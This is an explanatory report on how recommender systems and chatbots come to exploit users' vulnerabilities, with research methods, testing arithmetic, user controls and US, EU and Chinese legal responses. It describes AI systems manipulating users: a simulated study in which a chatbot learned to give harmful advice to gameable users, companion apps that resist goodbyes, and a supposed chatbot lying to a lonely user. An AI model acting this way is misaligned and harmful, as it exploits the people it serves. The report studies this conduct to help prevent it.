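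That group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost. Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had previously shown some of these people too little celebrity content for them to reveal that they liked it. Their responses to the reminders revealed this, and the recommender then showed them more related videos.

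In the recommender's training, this counted as successful exploration. A platform could avoid the problem by keeping users' responses to a safeguard out of the training data, and it should continue measuring use after the safeguard ends. The same problem could occur with a chatbot if users gave a thumbs-up to a charming suggestion to take a break and training then made the chatbot more charming in general.

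### Penalizing changes in preferences

Changing the objective doesn't stop a system from making its users easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating such changes before release and training the recommender to avoid them. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
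2. Train a model to infer each person's preferences from their history and to predict their next choice.
3. Let this model stand in for the user. It responds to the new recommender, adds each simulated choice to the history and updates its estimate of the person's preferences.
4. Compare the predicted preferences with a baseline that the designers consider reasonably safe.
5. Train the recommender with a score that also counts how much the person would have valued its choices under the baseline.

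Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, so the score, with equal weights, is:

score = value under current preferences + value under starting preferences + value under "natural" preferences

Suppose a recommender has led someone to value betting tips at 9. They valued the tips at 1 when they joined, and would still value them at 1 without the recommender's influence. A betting tip then scores 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. A cooking clip that they would value at 6 in all three cases scores 18, so the recommender no longer gains by creating the interest in betting.

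Choosing the baseline is difficult. Using the starting preferences alone would penalize an app that helped someone discover the cello. It would also treat any weakness a person already had as safe. If A already lingered on body-comparison clips when they joined, showing A more of these clips would not count as a change.

The second baseline is meant to represent how people's preferences would develop without the recommender. Ideally, it would be the preferences people would form if they could see all the content and choose freely. Nobody can observe those, so Carroll and colleagues use the preferences people would develop with random recommendations. But random recommendations from a catalogue full of dieting videos would also influence people.

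They tested the method on simulated users. The columns in this table show a recommender that considers only the next choice and two that plan ahead:

| Value to users, judged by | Next choice only | Plans ahead, no penalty | Plans ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

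The first row shows what an engagement-driven company would see. Without the penalty, planning ahead gives the best result in that row and the worst in the other two. The penalty reverses this, but lowers engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but few companies would consider a 30% drop slight. The reduction is about 8% compared with the recommender that considers only the next choice.

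The method worked almost as well when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, which matters because no company can observe its users' true preferences. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that people with certain preferences were more predictable, which created an incentive for the recommender to change users' preferences. They also assumed that they roughly knew how preferences lead to choices. The penalty would not necessarily prevent compulsive use, because a person can lose control without any change in what they like.

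### How superstimuli emerge in a simulation

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) studied a different danger, in which optimization changes the user's surroundings but not the user. A simulated person moves around a grid looking for squares that meet five needs, ordered from shelter to creative expression as in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. Each useful square has an attractiveness and a rate at which it meets a need. The person returns to the most attractive square they know and stays until the need is satisfied or a more basic one becomes urgent.

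In a supportive grid, a square's attractiveness matches how well it meets a need. Lehman then added squares that strongly attract people who need belonging but satisfy that need slowly, as a social media feed might. If a square satisfies the need at a quarter of the normal rate, a person must stay more than four times as long, because the need also grows back while they wait. People spent more time on these squares and met fewer of their needs overall.

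In a second experiment, Lehman started with the supportive grid and let an optimization program change the belonging squares. When the program maximized engagement, people's needs were also better satisfied at first. The two measures then diverged, and the program ended with many squares that were very attractive but barely satisfying, although making superstimuli was not part of its objective. When it instead maximized the number of needs met, it produced squares that were both attractive and satisfying, and engagement also rose.

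This matches the pattern in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where a little optimization helps and more of it does harm. It also depends on the assumption that attractiveness and satisfaction can vary separately. Lehman uses Maslow's hierarchy only as a simple example. A real system cannot directly measure whether someone is flourishing, which is a harder problem. Lehman suggests that language models could help estimate it, and found that one could roughly tell whether the simulated person was flourishing from a description of their activities. Lehman also warns that maximizing any fixed measure of well-being could lead to paternalism or manipulation.

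Later work has addressed compulsive use more directly. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to study recommenders with light and heavy users, and examines whether the measurements available to a recommender can predict overuse in time to prevent it. It concludes that the recommender significantly affects whether addictive tendencies develop.

### Limiting profiles and memory

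Another way to prevent targeting is to give the system less information. In the earlier example of a chatbot that earns approval, harmful advice earned more approval than good advice only if a user was more than 56% likely to be gameable. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a coarser profile leaves the system with only one cue, which is ten times as common among gameable users as among others. A user with this cue then has about a 17% chance of being gameable, so training would favour good advice.

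Coarser profiles can't remove what people reveal in conversation. In the simulated training study, the chatbot learned to treat gameable users differently even when it had no notes about them. Deleting memory between sessions at least stops such clues from accumulating over months.

Giving a system less information about its users also has a drawback. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on average approval fits a model to an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. People whose preferences are in the minority on several traits get a model that suits them badly on all of them. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalized models on the LaMP benchmark, but a model that does a task better is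 not necessarily better for the user.

Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of manipulation and proposes "bounded personalization", in which the model adapts to each person within safety rules that apply to everyone. For example, a user could choose blunt or gentle answers, but no profile could make the model recommend a relapse. Such rules work best against harm that is visible in a single answer, but dependence can develop over hundreds of conversations that would each pass a safety check.

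Information about a person can also make answers safer. Cunningham and colleagues note that a feed full of diet videos may be fine for many people but could disproportionately affect someone with an eating disorder. A chatbot that no longer has a record of the disorder may likewise give that person dieting tips that would be harmless for most users.

A developer could therefore separate facts used to help from signals used to hold attention. The system would use a record of someone's past anorexia to block dieting advice, but not to predict what will keep them watching. This is hard to enforce because other data can stand in for the missing fact. The clips A finished would lead a recommender to the same videos without any medical record. An auditor could look for such substitutes by comparing the feeds of people with and without the condition, but nobody seems to have published a field test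 of this separation.

### Testing for harm to a few users

A developer who can't prevent every form of targeting needs to find the cases that remain. If a share *p* of users is at risk, the chance that a random test group of *n* people includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

| Share of users at risk | Test users needed to include at least one | Test users needed to include at least ten |
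|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | About 780 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 15,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 157,000 |

Testers who include only one at-risk person may still miss the harm, since one bad result in 149 could be chance. The four-week ChatGPT trial had 981 people spread over nine combinations of voice and topic. If 2% had been at risk, each combination would have included about two at-risk people.

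Larger tests don't help much if the developer looks only at averages. Suppose a change makes 2% of users worse off by one standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the developer would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. If it could identify the vulnerable users beforehand and test only them, it would need about 16 in each group. If only one user in 10,000 were vulnerable, a test of all users would need over 1.5 billion people in each group, while a test of vulnerable users would still need about 16.

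Platforms can also examine the users with the most extreme results. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of reducing average exposure. Several staff at their workshop often saw large differences by country, age or amount of use, while others found that most ranking changes affected groups in similar proportions. Comparisons by age or country would miss a vulnerable group that is spread evenly across ages and countries.

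Simulated users let a developer create as many rare cases as it wants. A tester can write two versions of the same conversation, one of which suggests that the user is lonely or easily led, and check whether the system's advice changes. Williams and colleagues did this with the restaurant owner who was tempted to take methamphetamine. But a test only covers the cues that the tester includes. Williams and colleagues' model also learned to target people who owned red things, which few testers would have thought to try. Developers who train with safety examples or a filter still need such tests, because the researchers tried both methods and neither reliably removed the behaviour.

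It is uncertain how closely simulated users resemble real ones. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) had AI models play customers and compared their choices with the results of real experiments. With the company's customer data, the simulation matched the real results in 15 of 20 tests of clicks and 16 of 20 tests of subscriptions. With profiles based on survey data, it matched only 12 of the 20 click tests. The simulation was much less accurate when the models rated each option separately instead of comparing two.

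Those experiments did not test whether AI models can imitate people in crisis or people who use an app compulsively. These users may be harder to simulate, because companies have less data on them and compulsive use develops over weeks. For now, tests with simulated vulnerable users can show that a system can target users harmfully, but not how many real people it would affect.

### What OpenAI does about dependence

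OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, alongside suicide and self-harm. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. One test checks that ChatGPT avoids replies that might reinforce this reliance.

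OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and said the update had reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The figures come from its own tests and from reviews by clinicians. They measure what the model wrote and don't show whether any users became less dependent. The share of responses that still fall short also depends on the starting rate. If 10% fell short before the update, 2% to 3.5% still would.

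OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company's models should behave. Its goals include preventing serious harm to users. The company also wants its models to be useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers.

With compulsive use, what someone asks for may not be what they need. For example, someone who has resolved to sleep by midnight may still ask a chatbot at three in the morning to continue the story. A model that remembers the resolution could mention it, but a model without memory has only the request to respond to.

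## User controls and legal limits

People can also set their own limits without waiting for developers to change the system. The tools range from a reminder that users can dismiss with one tap to an app that stays locked until morning. Lawmakers and courts have started to set limits too, partly because the people who most need these tools may never turn them on.

### Reminders, resets and lockouts

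Reminders are easy to ignore. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could enter a passcode to keep watching. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, the tool reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Buttons for rejecting content also have limited effects. In 2022 Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons with data from more than 20,000 volunteers. "Not interested" prevented about 11% of recommendations similar to the rejected video, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

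TikTok and Instagram also let people reset their recommendations. Suppose user A from the earlier example resets them after the system has learned to favour body-comparison clips. If A responds to new clips as before, the system will return to the same estimates after 20 clips of 30 seconds each, or ten minutes of viewing. A reset therefore helps mainly people whose interests have already changed.

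A more lasting option is a feed that doesn't use personal data. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer one but lets them keep the personalized feed as the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling, because its apps kept switching them back to the profiled one.

Stricter tools, such as lockouts, generally reduce screen time more but also frustrate people into abandoning them, according to a review of earlier tools in *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023). In one project, users tended to start with difficult restrictions and gradually move to easier ones.

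### An interface that users can switch

Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, of whom 40% were already trying to take more control of their time there. Only 37% of the changes people wanted were about spending less time, while 51% were about the kind of videos they watched, which a time limit can't change.

The researchers then built an Android app for watching YouTube, with three versions. Explore opened with popular videos, played the next video automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. Focus opened with a search box and hid recommendations unless the user turned some on. Switch let people move between the two. Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube use tried each version for a week and rated their sessions from 1 to 7:

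| Median result | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

People spent more time in Focus than in Explore but still rated Focus higher. Judged by minutes alone, Focus would have looked like a failure. Switch did significantly better than Focus only on satisfaction. Switch let people leave Focus mode freely, so it was a very weak commitment device. Lukoff and colleagues think it worked because it kept temptations out of sight until people asked for them.

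The comparison probably makes Focus and Switch look better than they are, since the researchers made Explore distracting on purpose. People also always used Switch last, after two weeks of getting used to the app. None of the recommendations were personalized because of YouTube's restrictions on data, so the trial doesn't show how well Focus would compete with a feed tailored to a user's weaknesses. The researchers also didn't measure how much time people still spent on YouTube itself.

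### Whether the people most at risk use these tools

Participants in the SwitchTube trial were heavy users, with a median of 87 minutes a day on YouTube's mobile app, but the researchers had invited only people who already wanted to change. In the time-limit experiment described earlier, limits helped people with high addiction scores most, yet only 5% of those surveyed at the start were already using an app to limit their phone use. People who don't recognize their own weakness have little reason to set limits, and there seems to be no good measure of how many compulsive users set them without a researcher's help.

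Children often depend on their parents to set limits, and few parents do. In January 2024 the head of Snap, which owns Snapchat, told the US Senate that parents had linked about 400,000 teenagers' accounts to its parental controls. The app had around 20 million teenage users in the United States, so the controls covered about 2% of them.

If parents have to turn protection on, children whose parents do nothing get the personalized feed. Several new laws therefore change the default, so that children don't get a personalized feed unless a parent turns it on.

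### California and New York on personalized feeds

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, calls a feed "addictive" if it uses information about the viewer or their device to select or rank other users' posts (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). A company needs verified parental consent to show such a feed to someone it knows is under 18. It must also let parents limit daily access, with one hour as the default. From January 2027, companies will have to follow state regulations on checking users' ages, so not knowing a child's age will no longer exempt them from these requirements.

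Despite the word "addictive", the definition doesn't require compulsive use. It covers a feed of cello lessons as well as one of betting tips. A child can still see search results and posts from creators they have asked to follow, and the definition doesn't seem to cover a feed that shows the same popular clips to everyone. The law therefore restricts choosing posts for their appeal to a particular child, but not for their appeal to people in general. In the Netflix simulation, replacing personalized recommendations with the most popular titles reduced engagement by only 12%, although short-video feeds may depend more on personalization. The definition also covers only media that users generate or share, which may leave out a chatbot's replies and videos generated by the company itself.

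Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, argued that the law violates the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech. They said their feeds express a message, roughly that the company thinks the user will find these posts interesting. On 5 August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues. He held that the companies merely rely on predictions of what will keep someone engaged, so a personalized feed is "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's example of a platform that shows cat videos because an algorithm predicts the user will watch them, not because its executives think cats are good. Removing posts about self-harm, by contrast, reflects a value judgement.

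The mirror comparison is less accurate as a description of what feeds do. In the earlier worked example, A was twice as likely as B to finish a body-comparison clip, but the system showed A four times as many of these clips. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, what people watch can also differ greatly from what they value. Under Davila's reasoning, companies could also argue that a feed with more editorial judgement deserves more protection.

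An earlier appeal, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), had left this question open. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit mostly rejected an industry group's challenge to SB 976, but held that each company's feed needed separate examination. It did block a rule that let parents hide the number of likes on posts. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, the court reasoned that the state could instead encourage websites to offer voluntary filters.

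The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to California's law on behalf of teenagers rather than companies. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, argues that the law stops teenagers from receiving other people's speech without a parent's permission. A lonely teenager whose parents would refuse consent could lose a way to find support, such as the self-compassion content that some people with eating disorders found through social media.

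Davila again refused to block the law later in August, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies appealed, and MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state filed its response with the Ninth Circuit in October. There is no evidence yet of how the law affects children's use.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, takes a similar approach by requiring parental consent for personalized feeds and for notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after the rules are final.

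### The European Union on addictive design

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to users' physical and mental well-being. Because the law regulates these risks instead of banning one kind of feed, the European Commission can look at personalization together with features that work on nearly everyone, such as autoplay.

The Commission's first concluded case on addictive design was about TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU in 2024 and made a binding commitment not to bring it back. The case didn't show whether the programme's former users spent less time on TikTok.

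In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main app broke the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalized recommender. It also said that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and that parental controls take time and skill for parents to use. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook on 10 July 2026. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. A preliminary finding doesn't require a company to change anything, because the company can respond before the Commission decides.

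### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to banning exploits as such. One clause of Article 5, in force since February 2025, prohibits an AI practice if all of these conditions apply:

- The AI system exploits a vulnerability of a person or a specific group.
- The vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- The system materially distorts the person's behaviour, either by design or in effect.
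- This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Regulators don't need to prove that an engineer meant to exploit anyone, because showing the effect is enough. This matters for recommenders and chatbots because they can learn to exploit a weakness without any concept of it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The harm threshold excludes many everyday self-control problems. Phone overuse in the time-limit experiment cost people about $80 a year on average, which would probably not count as significant harm, but ruinous gambling losses or a relapse into an eating disorder could. The Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could add up the harm from many evenings, even if each evening's harm would seem trivial.

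The clause can protect a single person, but only if their weakness comes from one of the listed causes. If A is recovering from anorexia, the disorder might qualify as a disability. But a healthy, financially secure adult who can't stop watching poker clips has no obvious claim, however precisely the feed has learned that weakness. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines interpret a "specific" social or economic situation as one shared by a vulnerable group, not one unique to an individual. In principle they also exclude loneliness, because anyone can be lonely.

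A weakness unique to one person therefore generally falls outside this clause, as do some weaknesses that many people share. The gameable users in the simulated training study were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and neither trait is on the list. Children are clearly covered, and the guidelines give the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and creates personalized, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

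Another clause of Article 5, which has no list of vulnerabilities, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to significant harm. A chatbot that lies to keep a lonely user talking might meet this test. A feed that only shows someone real poker clips uses no obvious deception, and the viewer may know exactly what is happening. There seems to be no published decision applying either clause to a feed or a companion chatbot, so courts could still read them more broadly.

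### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

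A three-hour reminder would rarely or never have appeared in the four-week ChatGPT trial, where even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. It may reach people who role-play all night, but not someone who opens a companion 40 times a day for five minutes at a time. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but the legislature removed this restriction before passing the bill.

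China's internet regulator proposed more detailed rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required emotional companions to let users leave easily. Unlike the timed reminder, the exit requirement would address the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps.

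The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene in serious cases. A provider, like a gambling company, could use the same assessment to protect a dependent user or to keep them paying. The draft limited this risk somewhat by requiring separate consent before providers could train models on users' conversations. Public evidence doesn't yet show whether the Californian or Chinese approach reduces dependence.

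### Proposals on AI and betting promotions

The SAFE Bet Act, a bill that the US Congress has not passed, would stop betting companies from using AI to track individual customers' gambling and send them personalized promotions. It would also ban AI-generated products such as microbets, which are bets on small events within a match.

The earlier free-bet example shows how such a ban could work. The company gained £100 by giving a £10 free bet to a customer who chased losses, but lost £7 on someone who bet once a week. If it had to make the same offer to everyone, it would lose money once there were more than 14 weekly bettors for each customer who chased losses. The company might then drop the free bet. If customers who chase losses were more common, the offer would still make money, and the ban would not protect them.

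This protection would not depend on what a customer clicked, unlike the consent rules in the Sky Betting case. But a broad ban on tracking could also prevent a company from detecting harm, unless the law allowed tracking for that purpose.

### The addiction verdict against Meta and Google

Lawsuits usually address past harm to a particular person. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, and awarded her $6 million. On 9 June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

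Other plaintiffs have had less success. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused in November to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. A verdict for an individual user therefore doesn't mean that institutions can recover the costs of widespread harm.

Section 230, a federal law, broadly protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs in these cases argue that the product's design is at fault. Free-speech critics object to this theory. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026), about a separate case in New Mexico, warns that it lets states get around both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Design and speech are hard to separate, since autoplay would hardly hold anyone's attention without videos worth watching. But the same clips can be harder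 to stop watching when the next one starts by itself, and a court can consider that effect without judging what the clips say.

### The $567 million order that left the feed alone

In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta in March 2026, and on 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay another $567 million. The money would go into a five-year fund, with $420 million for treatment, PPC Land reports.

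The order leaves the feed unchanged. Judge Biedscheid concluded that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay "require legislative or executive branch action" (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). Other platforms also use these features, so restricting only Meta could put it at an unreasonable disadvantage. The judge also found the state's proposals on algorithms vague and thought ordering them would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230.

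Davila had ruled a day earlier that minors' personalized feeds are probably not protected speech. He was considering a law that requires parental consent, while Biedscheid was considering a court-ordered redesign of one company's ranking, and neither ruling binds the other court. Biedscheid also ordered Meta to hide like counts on minors' accounts by default, although the Ninth Circuit, which does not cover New Mexico, had blocked California's rule on like counts.

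Meta must also stop most notifications to under-18s in New Mexico at night and during school hours, prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with them, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. According to Meta's data, the top 1% of the state's teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. The cap would affect them, but it would not help a teenager who has resolved to quit and still watches for 20 minutes every night.

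Meta had no deadline for introducing the features and planned to appeal, Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. There is no evidence yet that the measures work.

### The scientific dispute

The judge accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexican children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern they would not have without social media. These children make up 21% of those with any mental health concern, which implies that about 48 of every 100 children have one. Meta's expert disputed the analysis, but the judge found his presentation of the data incomplete.

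Such estimates depend on knowing how much of the link between social media and distress is causal. The Dutch diary studies and Meta's own study of Instagram users could not establish this. A statewide estimate also can't identify the ten children, whereas the Los Angeles jury had to decide what had harmed one woman. The jurors could use evidence about her life that no survey contains, but they couldn't observe how she would have fared without the apps.

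Researchers also disagree about how much to blame particular features. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist, told the Associated Press that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations have played a very important role in adolescents' problematic use. She was disappointed that the order left them in place. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital media, said it is unclear which features do the most harm because they work together. She said there is stronger evidence that vulnerable children are more susceptible to these designs. Neither the 90-hour cap nor California's consent rule distinguishes those children from others of the same age.
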